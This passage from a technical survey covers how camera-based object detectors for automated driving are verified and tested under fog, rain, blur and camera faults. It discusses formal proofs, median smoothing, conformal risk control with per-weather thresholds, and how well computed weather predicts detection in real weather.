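The closest existing work is *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026), which extends the DeepG approach to a camera that turns or shifts while viewing a flat object such as a traffic sign. Its proofs assume that the lens distortion is known and has already been corrected, so they do not cover an error in k₁.

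In their results, the share of images with a guarantee falls quickly as the range of changes grows. Without splitting the range into separate proofs, they proved that a digit classifier held on 76% of the images for camera turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. For traffic-sign classifiers, verification took 89 minutes on average and produced no proofs. A classifier that reports whether a runway is visible held on 16% of the images for camera shifts of up to 10 cm, and on 1% for rotations of up to 1°.

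None of these proofs covers an object detector over a range of k₁ or in fog computed from distance. The detector proofs deal with noise, brightness, contrast and other small pixel changes, and the geometric proofs are for classifiers. For fog, the lines for each pixel are easy to calculate. The main obstacle is probably keeping the limits tight through a full-sized detector while the image changes far more than in any of the detector proofs.

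### Blur

Blur is easy to encode if it has a fixed shape and only its strength varies. If a setting a blends the sharp image with a blurred copy, each pixel equals (1 − a) times its sharp value plus a times its blurred value. This is linear in a, so the verifier needs no approximation to encode the blur. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) noted that its verifier could handle convolutions of an image, provided that flat-sided regions describe the set of altered images.

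An equal blend of a sharp image and a blurred one keeps a sharp core at each point and adds a faint halo, whereas a blur of half the width, like that from a slightly defocused lens, spreads each point into a small disc. To cover a range of defocus, an engineer could blend between discs of nearly equal width, one pair at a time, but would have to add a margin for the difference between the blend and the true disc.

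*veriFIRE* (2026), a case study on a wildfire detection system, instead uses the sensor manufacturer's formula for how a target appears in a small patch of the image. The formula has four parameters: two for the target's position, one for the width of the blur and one for the target's intensity. It is too complicated for current verifiers, so the team trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The verifier then treats the two as one network with four inputs. The proof therefore applies to the imitation, whose error the team considers negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

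### Guarantees from random noise

*Detection as Regression* (2020) introduced median smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each, and takes the median position of each box edge. The method works for detectors of any size because it uses only the detector's outputs.

The median works better than the average here because a few extreme results barely move it, while they can shift an average a long way. Unless the results are bounded, an average gives no guarantee. The median is also always a position that the detector produced for one of the copies.

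Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let ε be the largest allowed image change, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. For any change up to ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy results:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

If ε is half of σ, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles, because Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31 and Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If those percentiles are 3 pixels apart for the left edge of a pedestrian's box, no image change of size ε can move the median edge by more than 3 pixels.

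The program estimates the percentiles from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. With 1,000 copies, it can use roughly the 263rd and 738th smallest values, and each limit is then correct with 99.9% confidence. A box has eight limits, so all eight are correct with at least 99.2% confidence.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, which is less accurate because it runs only on noisy images. More noise permits a larger ε but makes objects harder to find, and strong noise can bring a detector's mAP close to zero. Smoothing is also slow, since processing 20 camera images per second would require 20,000 detector runs per second.

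The permitted change is far too small to cover fog. With σ at 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, and ε at half of σ, the total change to the image can be at most 0.125. Fog with a visibility of 100 m changes a single pixel of the coat by 0.54, more than four times the limit for the whole image.

### How far the proofs reach

The 2026 contest included a classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the tasks for that classifier change only a single pixel. Another problem uses small networks that recognise indoor objects while the camera moves by 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025°.

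Accuracy falls as the allowed changes grow, even when developers train a network specifically for proofs. One of the contest's CIFAR-10 classifiers is right on 83.5% of ordinary images and provably right on 66.0% when every pixel may change by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are only 57.2% and 35.5%.

When a transformation has only a few parameters, a program can search them directly, even for a very large network. Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, 2023) found the most harmful combination of rotation, scaling and similar changes for the classifier ResNet50 in a few seconds per image. Such a search is a proof only if it includes a valid limit on how much the output can change between the points it tries.

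Verification programs can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the contest's main track, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers eventually want each program to output a proof that other software can check. Until then, an engineer who uses one program's result in a safety argument should confirm it with another.

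Even a correct proof covers only the images that the formula can produce. Suppose a verifier showed, using Koschmieder's law, that a detector finds a pedestrian at every visibility from 100 to 200 m. The proof would assume exact distances, evenly thick fog and a fixed fog brightness A. It would not apply to a fog bank that starts halfway to the pedestrian, or to a camera that raises its gain in dull light. The engineer could also let A vary, for example over the range of 0.64 to 0.86 that Mohamed and Huang took from real fog images. That would make the proof harder, and only tests with real cameras in real fog can show whether the formula is close enough.

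## Limiting the share of missed objects in each weather condition

Worst-case proofs cover every strength of a change, but so far only for changes much smaller than real fog. A statistical tolerance can cover real fog and detectors of any size, but it limits only the average share of objects missed per image, which must not exceed α. The engineer meets this limit by adjusting the confidence threshold, without changing the detector itself.

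### From a miss budget to a threshold

A fixed score threshold does not control the miss rate. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two small detectors on the same test images and raised an alarm whenever a box scored at least 0.5. One detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4%. To miss at most 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42.

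Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, finds such a threshold from labelled data. For a detector, it works like this:

1. Run the detector on n labelled images, the calibration images.
2. For each possible threshold, compute the share of objects missed in each image and average these shares over the images. Call the average R.
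3. Take the highest threshold that satisfies the condition

n/(n+1) · R + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

With 100 images and a budget of 0.2, a threshold with a measured miss share of 0.19 passes because the left side of the inequality is 20/101, or about 0.198. A threshold with a miss share of 0.20 fails because the left side is 21/101, or about 0.208.

The term 1/(n+1) accounts for the next image, whose labels are unknown. The formula uses the worst case, in which the detector misses every object in that image, and requires the average over all n+1 images to stay within the budget. If the new image was equally likely to be any of the n+1, its expected miss share is at most that average. The term matters most for small samples and strict budgets. A budget of 1% needs at least 99 calibration images, even if the detector misses nothing in them.

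The method also requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss. The share of missed objects meets this requirement because a lower threshold only adds boxes. The share of boxes that are false alarms can go up or down as the threshold drops, so the same formula cannot limit it.

The budget limits the average miss share over images and over possible sets of calibration images, but an engineer has only one set. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated a test on COCO with 1,000 random splits and a budget of 10%. The miss share averaged 9.96%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so many single splits slightly exceeded the budget.

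### SeqCRC

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a detector's whole output in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. Their procedure, SeqCRC, first sets the confidence threshold. It then calibrates how far to enlarge the remaining boxes so that they cover enough of the true objects, and which labels to include as possible for each box. They calibrated on 2,500 COCO images and tested on another 2,500. With a limit of 2% for the first step, DETR kept 18.9 boxes per image and YOLOv8x kept 11.7, and both stayed within the limit.

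In these tests, the first step only counted boxes, so if an image shows three pedestrians and the detector puts three boxes on lampposts, the loss is zero. The margin step checks positions, but a missed pedestrian can count as covered if a neighbour's enlarged box reaches far enough. SeqCRC also sets no limit on false alarms.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal repeated four of the YOLOv8x experiments. Their thresholds kept almost the same number of boxes as the original ones, but their margins were much smaller. In one configuration, boxes grew by a factor of 1.24 in length and width, compared with 4.54 in the original. The difference is probably due to an error in the published code, which misplaces YOLO's boxes when it processes several images at once. The original results still met their budget because the procedure enlarged the misplaced boxes until they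 covered the objects. Meeting a conformal budget is therefore no evidence that a detector is good, and an engineer also has to check how much the boxes were enlarged.

### Why hours of fog break the assumption

The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) defines this as every order of the images being equally probable. Images drawn at random from one large collection meet this condition, but images from a car that has just driven into fog do not, because the next few thousand will be foggy too.

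Suppose 90% of the calibration images show clear weather and 10% show fog, and at the chosen threshold the detector misses 15% of objects in clear weather and 60% in fog. The overall miss share is 19.5%, which is within a budget of 20%, but a car that spends the morning in fog still misses 60% of objects during that time.

Farinhas and colleagues give each calibration image a weight between 0 and 1 according to its relevance to the new image. The expected miss share is then at most

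α + Σ w̃ᵢ · dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight of image i divided by one plus the sum of all weights. The distance dᵢ, from 0 to 1, measures how much the probabilities change if image i and the new image swap places. It is 0 for exchangeable images. In practice dᵢ is usually unknown, and so is how far the true limit lies above α. Weighting also reduces the effective amount of data. If each image counts 1% less than the one after it, the weights never add up to more than 99, however many images there are.

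Giving foggy images a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0 in effect sets a separate threshold for fog.

### One threshold for each condition

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal tested separate thresholds with YOLOv8x, which they did not retrain. Their loss is stricter than SeqCRC's box count because an object counts as found only if a box of the right type (vehicle, two-wheeler or person) matches it. The test images came from BDD100K and from DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, sand and snow. They calibrated on half of the images from each condition and tested on the other half, with the limit on the share of missed objects set at 20%.

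| Test images | Threshold | Share missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, each of the four conditions | Its own | 0.188–0.194 | 1.6–6.2 |
| DAWN, fog | One for all conditions | 0.251 | – |
| BDD100K, night | From clear days | 0.28–0.36 | – |
| BDD100K, night | Its own | Within 0.20 | 43–117 |

With the common threshold, the share of missed objects in fog exceeded the budget in 98% of 200 random splits, so an unlucky split does not explain the failure. The success of the separate thresholds is less informative, because random halves of one collection are exchangeable by design, and for calibration sets of about 100 images the theory predicts a miss share between 0.18 and 0.20. The experiment confirms this calculation but does not test whether a threshold set on one collection of foggy roads keeps the miss share within the budget on another.

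The last column matters most for a car. At 20 images per second, 117 false alarms per image amount to 2,340 per second. Software that tracks objects from image to image could discard false alarms that appear only once, but a braking system could hardly use the raw detections directly. A limit on missed objects therefore has to be combined with a limit on false alarms, and for some conditions no threshold will meet both.

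### Setting the price first

The team also developed a rule that starts from the price. The user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. Suppose a box has a probability p of showing a real object. Keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λ · p. Keeping is cheaper, or at least no dearer, if

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the detector keeps every box with a probability of at least 10%. For a box at 15%, the expected loss is 0.85 if the detector keeps it and 1.35 if the detector drops it.

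The rule requires real probabilities, and confidence scores are not probabilities. The team therefore trained a separate model on 21,831 labelled BDD100K images to estimate p from the score, the box's size and position, its overlap with other boxes and the network's internal values. On other BDD100K images, the estimates differed from the true shares by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. In DAWN's fog images, the estimates were too low. Among boxes with an estimated probability near 9.1%, the cut-off for λ = 10, 17% were real. The rule would therefore drop some boxes in fog that are worth keeping under the user's chosen λ.

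With λ fixed, the total cost hardly changed when each weather condition had its own threshold, staying between 0.98 and 1.03 times the total cost with a single threshold. This does not contradict the DAWN result, because fixing λ does not limit misses. If fog makes objects harder to find, the threshold with the lowest total cost may stay nearly the same while the detector misses more of them. A manufacturer that must keep the share of missed objects below a maximum therefore still needs to limit that share in each condition.

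### Recognising the weather on the road

A car can use a fog threshold only if it can detect fog. The team tried to recognise the weather from camera images, but this did not isolate fog. Weather services are no substitute because, as *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* (2026) points out, they are often too coarse to show a local fog bank.

If the car misjudges the weather, it applies the wrong threshold, which can push the share of missed objects over the limit. Suppose the detector misses 19% of objects in fog with the fog threshold and 35% with the clear-weather threshold. If the car mistakes one foggy image in ten for clear weather, the miss share in fog is 0.9 · 0.19 + 0.1 · 0.35 = 0.206, just over a limit of 20%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the foggy images that the car misjudges may differ from the rest.

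The alternative is to compute a threshold for each condition and always use the lowest. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected loss within the set limit in every condition, and the car does not have to recognise which condition it is in. But at noon the car would use a threshold chosen for the worst night, which would cause extra false alarms.

### Counting drives instead of images

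Images from one drive resemble each other, so a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand independent ones. Patel and Jung (2026) examine this problem for a laser-scanner detector for cars in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. They limited the share of wrong detections among those the detector accepts, which limits false alarms rather than misses. When they treated every frame as independent, thresholds chosen in clear weather often let this share exceed a 10% limit in rain. When they treated whole recordings as the independent units, they had too little data to show whether the limit held in rain.

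Their rainy daytime test data from nuScenes consist of 968 frames from only 24 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds each. Counting scenes instead of frames would also matter for a miss budget. With a budget of 20%, the highest acceptable measured miss share is 19.9% if the frames are treated as 968 independent images, but 16.7% if each of the 24 scenes is counted once with its average miss share.

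Patel and Jung also want a limit that holds with a stated probability for the one threshold in use, instead of on average over many calibrations. A limit of 1% at 95% confidence requires at least 299 independent recordings in that weather, all without error.

### Objects that no threshold recovers

In the tests of Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 11% to 18% of the objects had no matching box even at a confidence of 0.001. No threshold can recover these objects, so a 10% limit on missed objects could not be met. A 20% limit left only 2 to 9 percentage points for objects that the threshold removes, which helps to explain the many false alarms at night.

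Sandireddy also found that lowering the allowed miss rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of harmless images that set off an alarm from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9%. One of the detectors produced no box for the hardest fires.

On these images, YOLOv8x could not meet the SMIRK emergency brake's 7% limit on misses at any threshold. The comparison is unfair, though, because that limit covers only pedestrians within 50 m, while YOLOv8x's miss rates of 11% to 18% include objects at every distance. A limit for braking should count only objects within the stopping distance. It would then be easier to meet, and each miss it counted would be more serious.

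### What an average can hide

A detector can meet its overall limit on missed objects but exceed that limit for one kind of object. Sandireddy's detectors met their 5% target over all images with fire or smoke, but missed more than 8% of those that showed only smoke, which is often the first sign of a fire. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports that all eight pedestrian detectors it covers were significantly worse at finding children than adults in dry weather, and that rain raised the miss rate for every group. A detector could therefore meet a limit set for all pedestrians together while missing too many children.

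Engineers can calibrate each group separately if they have enough labelled images of it in each kind of weather, but they cannot do the same for each individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that no useful method can guarantee a limit on errors for every single input without assumptions about the data. A 20% limit on missed objects therefore does not give a particular pedestrian an 80% chance of being found. The detector may miss everyone in one image out of five, or miss the same person in dark clothes in every image as the car approaches.

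A different loss would address the second case. The engineer could treat each approach to a pedestrian as one unit and set its loss to 1 if the detector has not found that person by the time the car reaches its stopping distance, and to 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold never increases this loss, so conformal risk control still applies. The budget would then limit the share of approaches in which the detector finds the pedestrian too late. For a limit of 1% in fog, the engineer would need at least 99 recorded approaches in fog, and more if the detector is too late in any of them.

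## Whether altered images predict results with real cameras and real weather

Most of the tests described so far use photographs with computed fog, rain or blur. A detector that meets its tolerance on those photographs may not meet it with a real camera in real weather. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulated test can mislead. It can give false confidence by hiding failures that occur in reality, which can put a car on the road that fails to detect pedestrians in fog. It can also raise false alarms by showing failures that do not occur in reality, which wastes engineering time.

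Calling altered images realistic can mean that they look real, that a detector fails on the same objects in altered and real images, or that several detectors rank in the same order on both. The same ranking is enough for a buyer choosing the better of two detectors. A tolerance criterion needs more, because a requirement to find pedestrians up to 50 m away at a visibility of 100 m concerns particular objects in a particular fog.

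### Realistic looks and detection results

Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people 20 pairs of foggy street scenes. Both pictures in each pair had the same visibility, but one came from their Clear2Fog program and the other from an older dataset, Multifog KITTI. People found the Clear2Fog picture more realistic in 93% of the 440 comparisons.

Clear2Fog's better-looking fog did not improve detection. Mohamed and Huang trained the detector on computed fog from one of the two methods, then on real fog. Both methods used the same distance estimates. On other real fog images, the detector reached an mAP of 0.272 after training with Clear2Fog's mixed fog and 0.279 with the older method's fog, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

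Image similarity formulas are no more reliable as a guide. *Challenges of YOLO Series for Object Detection in Extremely Heavy Rain* (2023) relies on a comparison of simulated and real rain at 10, 15, 25 and 30 mm/h, using pixel error and structural similarity. The ImageNet-C results showed that pixel error is a poor measure of how much a change harms a detector. The comparison also does not check simulated rain heavier than 30 mm/h.

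Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 report more than one kind of measure, such as sensor data and driving behaviour. The rest therefore cannot show whether a closer match in one leads to a closer match in another.

### Computed fog against fog in a chamber

Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, compared computed fog with fog made of real droplets. PAVIN is a 30 m long hall in Clermont-Ferrand, France, that can produce fog of a chosen visibility. They built a street scene inside it and filmed 100 people walking a fixed route in clear air and in fog. They used Koschmieder's law to add computed fog to the clear images, and ran the detector YOLOv3 on all the images.

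The detector's score was the area under its precision-recall curve at an IoU threshold of 0.7. For pedestrians without bulky accessories, it scored 0.74 in clear air and 0.64 in real fog with a visibility of about 23 m. In simulated fog, the score was 6% to 8% lower than in real fog, or about 0.60. For people carrying things such as backpacks or umbrellas, the gap between real and simulated fog reached 13%.

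These gaps are large relative to the loss that fog causes, which is what a fog test is meant to measure. For pedestrians without accessories, the loss was 0.10 in real fog and 0.14 to 0.15 in computed fog, so the computation overstated it by 40% to 50%. Segonne and Duthon suspect that the cause is the brightness of the computed fog, which they took from the brightest tenth of the pixels. Overstating the loss is the safer error, but with a different camera or scene the computation could understate it.

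The visibility in the hall also drifted between 19 and 26 m. By Koschmieder's law, a pedestrian at the far end of the route, 18 m from the camera, would keep 6% of the clear-air contrast at 19 m visibility and 13% at 26 m. Using the measured visibility for each image made the gap 2 to 3 percentage points wider than using a fixed 23 m, although it should have narrowed it. This is probably because the brightness error outweighed the visibility error.

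A fog chamber cannot reproduce distant pedestrians. At 18 m in fog with a visibility of 23 m, a person has the same contrast as at 47 m in fog with a visibility of 60 m, but appears 2.6 times as tall. A chamber test can therefore check the contrast of the computed fog, but not whether the detector finds small figures in it. Segonne and Duthon also compared average scores, which do not show whether YOLOv3 missed the same people in the chamber fog and the computed fog.

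### Rain rigs

Artificial rain raises the question of how hard it is really raining. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from the ROADVIEW project at PAVIN and at CARISSMA, an outdoor rain field:

| Facility | Setting (mm/h) | Measured rain (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
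| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

A detector that passes at CARISSMA's 50 mm/h setting has been shown to work in only 31 mm/h of rain. Published rain rates for the Virginia test track conflict, which is another reason to measure the rain during each test.

Even a correct average can mislead, because drops from a rig differ in size and speed from natural raindrops and are spread unevenly. Xia and colleagues measured drop size and speed at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m and compared the results with about 10,000 samples of real rain. For each straight path through the rig, they calculated the real rainfall it best represents. One of the two best paths corresponded to 11.5 ± 0.3 mm/h. They checked the sensor response only with a laser scanner, so a camera test would need a separate check.

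### A study of real rain on the road

In *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications*, Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2025) used images of real rain rather than artificial rain. They ran seven detectors, trained only on COCO, on daytime images from BDD100K, of which 2,903 were labelled "rainy" and 27,365 showed dry weather. They left out night images because a camera cannot hold its target brightness in the dark, which would have mixed the effects of rain and low light.

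| Detector and objects | Measure | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, all objects | AP at IoU 0.5 | 0.390 | 0.380 |
| YOLOv8m, all objects | AP at IoU 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.313 |
| YOLOv8x, medium objects | AP at IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.264 | 0.272 |
| RTMDet, large objects | AP at IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.512 | 0.448 |

Brophy and colleagues conclude that rain did not systematically harm detection. All seven detectors gave fewer wrong labels in rain, but all except DETR misplaced more boxes. The rainy images had paler colours and less background detail, which may have made some objects stand out.

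These results do not show that heavy rain is harmless. BDD100K's rain label covers both heavy rain and roads that are only wet. The rainy and dry images also show different streets and traffic, so easier scenes in the rainy images could have offset a loss caused by rain. Although the average barely changed, RTMDet's performance on large objects dropped by 12.5%. Large objects are often the closest, so they matter most for braking.

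The study gives reason for caution about computed rain. If a tool adds dense streaks to every image and the detector's score drops sharply, that drop may not occur in the rain that dashcams usually record. It may occur in a cloudburst, but no one can check this with a dataset that does not record the rainfall rate.

### Whether models rank in the same order

Researchers first examined this question for image classifiers. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues partly disagreed in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They found that some methods of training on altered images also helped with real changes in texture and blur, but not with photographs from other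 parts of the world.

More recently, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes on street scenes. It correlated their scores under ImageNet-C filters at level 3 with their scores on ACDC's real images. A correlation of 1 would mean that the real scores rise exactly in line with the synthetic ones.

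| Altered images | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 filters | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Models' results under the fog filter explain only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog (a correlation of 0.35, squared), and even results under the frost filter are a better predictor. One likely reason is that the fog filter does not take distance into account. The snow filter predicts well, although its images look quite different from real snow.

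Part of these correlations may reflect that some models are better at everything. Checking how well the models' scores on clear images predict their scores in real snow would show what the snow filter adds. A high correlation also does not show how large the loss is. If every model lost twice as much in real snow as in computed snow, the computed snow could still rank the models perfectly, but every limit derived from it would be too lenient. The study covers segmentation, and detectors may behave differently.

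### Whether training on altered images helps in real weather

If simulated fog resembles real fog in the ways that matter to a detector, training on it should help in real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues tested this in 2017 with their Foggy Cityscapes images. They took a Fast R-CNN detector trained on 3,475 clear street scenes, fine-tuned it on 550 images with simulated fog, and tested it on 33 real foggy images.

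| Training | Cars (AP) | People (AP) | All eight classes (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | 30.5 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Plus fog with 600 m visibility | 35.3 | 10.3 | 11.7 |
| Plus fog with 300 m visibility | 34.6 | 10.0 | 11.1 |

Detection of cars improved by almost 5 points, but detection of people did not improve. With only 33 images, a few cars could account for much of the gain. The comparison also lacks a detector that received the same extra training without fog, so part of the gain may come from the extra training itself.

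The much larger study by Mohamed and Huang found that training on fog gave no gain on real foggy images. They trained detectors on up to 270,000 images and tested them on 1,140 real foggy ones. The mAP was 0.065 after training on clear images, 0.063 after training on fog of a single density, and 0.059 after training on mixed fog. The fog-trained detectors did better than the clear-trained one only on computed fog.

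All three scores are very low, however. A detector trained on real images from the same foggy collection reached 0.255 on a held-out part of it. Differences in cameras, roads and traffic probably lowered the scores far more than the fog did, and could have hidden a small benefit from training on computed fog. Training on computed fog before real fog did help slightly, but only after the team raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) tenfold. The best result was then 0.267, from Multifog KITTI, the dataset that people had found less realistic.

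Beghdadi, Mallem and Beji (2022), in *Benchmarking Performance of Object Detection Under Image Distortions in an Uncontrolled Environment*, tried several kinds of damage at once. They trained YOLOv4-tiny on altered COCO images and tested it on altered images and on COCO photographs with natural flaws, which they had picked by hand. The table gives the change in average precision compared with ordinary training:

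| Type of damage | Altered images | Natural images | Number of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +61.7% | −2.8% | 21 |
| Motion blur | +86.3% | −5.2% | 32 |
| Noise | +47.2% | +1.0% | 44 |
| Defocus | +16.5% | +12.9% | 201 |
| Average of all types | +31.5% | +2.5% | – |

A difference in severity may explain most of the gap between the two averages. Beghdadi and colleagues note that the natural flaws were mild, and at level 2 of their ten levels the average gain on altered images was only 4.1%. For rain, the gain at level 2 was still 12.7%, but 21 natural images are too few to establish a disagreement. Comparisons like this one need altered and natural images of the same severity.

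### What altering a finished picture leaves out

A program that adds fog to a finished picture acts after the sensor instead of before it, and this changes the noise. Let n be the sensor noise in a pixel, and let J, A and t be the clear brightness, the fog brightness and the transmission from Koschmieder's law:

altered picture = t · (J + n) + A · (1 − t)

real foggy picture = t · J + A · (1 − t) + n

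The program reduces the noise along with the contrast, whereas a real camera adds noise after the fog has reduced the contrast. In the earlier example, the coat and the wall are 50 m away in fog with a visibility of 100 m. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the brightness difference of 0.40 in the clear picture is 20 times the noise. In the altered picture, the difference falls to 0.09 but is still 20 times the noise. In real fog, it would be about 4.5 times the noise. The altered picture therefore has unrealistically little noise, which can cause false confidence in the detector. Adding noise after simulating the fog would correct most of this error.

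The brightness scale causes another error. Koschmieder's law applies to amounts of light, and Sakaridis and colleagues point out that using it on an image assumes pixel values are proportional to light. Cameras usually store brightness on a curve that brightens dark areas. With a typical curve (an exponent of 2.2), real fog would give the coat a pixel value of 0.71 and the wall 0.75, a difference of 0.03 instead of 0.09. A program can avoid the error by undoing the curve, adding the fog and reapplying the curve, but only if the camera's curve is known.

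Exposure control and image processing can make detection with a real camera better or worse than altered images predict. In dull weather, a longer exposure can blur a moving pedestrian. Noise reduction can erase a faint pedestrian, while local contrast enhancement can make one easier to detect. Altering unprocessed sensor data and then running the camera's own software on it would include the processing, but not the exposure the camera would have used in the changed weather.

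Single images also don't show how long something blocks the camera's view. If a rain tool places new drops at random in every image, a drop hides a pedestrian in only one image and tracking software fills the gap. On a real windscreen, a drop can stay until the wiper returns. With a wipe every 1.5 s and 20 images per second, it can cover the same spot for 30 images, while a car at 50 km/h travels 21 m. Dirt can stay for the whole drive. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also includes images blurred by mist or dust on snowy days, when the temperature inside the car differed greatly from that outside.

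### Five groups of camera variation

To see what else common tests leave out, one can compare them with the five groups of camera problems that Shahbeigi and colleagues use. The groups come from earlier work by Li and colleagues. The last column compares them with the 15 filters of ImageNet-C and its extra spatter filter:

| Group | Examples | Coverage by ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece differences | Misaligned sensor, lens shape, electronic noise in the dark | Partial: noise and disc-shaped blur |
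| Change over time | Ageing electronics, worn lens, loose mounting, dirt getting inside | Almost none, apart from general blur |
| Usage | Scratches, contaminants, obstructions, displaced sensor | Partial: spatter |
| Environment | Too much or too little light, extreme temperature | Partial: brightness |
| System interactions | Windscreen distortion, unstable power, electromagnetic interference, attacks | Almost none |

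The optical studies described earlier fill some gaps, especially for focus variation and windscreens. Change over time remains the least covered group, because a tester can darken an image in a second but needs months or an ageing chamber to wear out a lens. The list leaves out fog, rain and snow, so an engineer has to combine it with a separate list of weather conditions.

Tests usually apply one change at a time, but an old car in fog can be affected by several at once. Suppose a detector needs 40% of the clear-air contrast in a pedestrian's outline. Fog with a visibility of 200 m leaves 55% at 40 m, and a worn lens leaves 50% of the fine detail, so the detector passes each test separately. It fails when the two are combined, because only 27% remains.

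Nobody can test all of the more than 80 million combinations in the list, let alone each in several kinds of weather. Software testers often cover every pair of settings at least once instead. One altered image can contain many pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen combinations would cover every pair for the 22 factors in the list. This approach would find the failure in fog with a worn lens but could miss one that also requires a low sun.

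### Matching real and altered images object by object

*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) explains that measuring the gap between synthetic and real images requires labelled real scenes that match the synthetic ones precisely, and that no such dataset existed for its purpose. Newer datasets come close. Wang and colleagues recorded 3,404 frames in snow and 1,604 in fog around Beijing. They also provide simulated bad weather, but they applied it to drives recorded in normal weather, so the real and altered images show different traffic. ACDC includes clear-weather photographs of the places it shows in bad weather, but the cars and pedestrians are different. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) has exact pairs of images of drones with and without bad weather, but both images in each pair are synthetic. It attributes most of the loss in detection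 performance to missed drones.

An engineer could create suitable image pairs with a parked car, an instrument that measures visibility, and some dummies and other parked cars at known distances. The car's camera records the scene in clear air and again when fog arrives, and a program adds fog of the measured visibility to the clear images. Brophy and colleagues warn that changing light prevents a perfect match even in a static scene, so the clear images should come from an overcast day.

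The engineer then has to compare the results for each object. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports an example with 53 pairs of images, each showing a simulated car interior and the same scene recreated in a real vehicle. A vision-language model answered questions about details such as a phone or a seat belt. In 89% of the comparisons, it was right on both images or wrong on both.

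Such a rate can look better than it is when failures are rare. Suppose a scene set contains 1,000 objects, and the detector misses 100 of them in real fog and 100 in computed fog:

| | Found in real fog | Missed in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Found in computed fog | 840 | 60 |
| Missed in computed fog | 60 | 40 |

The detector missed 100 objects in computed fog and 100 in real fog, but only 40 objects were missed in both. The results agree for 88% of the objects, compared with the 82% expected if the two sets of misses were unrelated. The most useful number for a tolerance criterion is the share of false passes, which are objects the detector found in computed fog but missed in real fog. There were 60 among the 900 it found in computed fog, or 6.7%.

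Some disagreement between results in computed fog and real fog is unavoidable, because a detector can give different answers even in two real fogs of the same density. Recording the same scene on two foggy days measures this variation, and computed fog should not be expected to match real fog more closely than that. Separate days also matter for the sample size. A 1% limit requires roughly 300 independent error-free cases, and photographs of 300 dummies taken on the same morning are not independent because they share the same fog.

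*FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset with three fog densities, recommends validating any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog. If the validation shows a consistent error, the engineer can correct the severity scale. For example, if a detector misses as many pedestrians in computed fog with a visibility of 120 m as in real fog with a visibility of 100 m, a requirement for real fog at 100 m should be tested in computed fog at 120 m. The correction applies only to the camera, distances and visibilities that the measurements covered.
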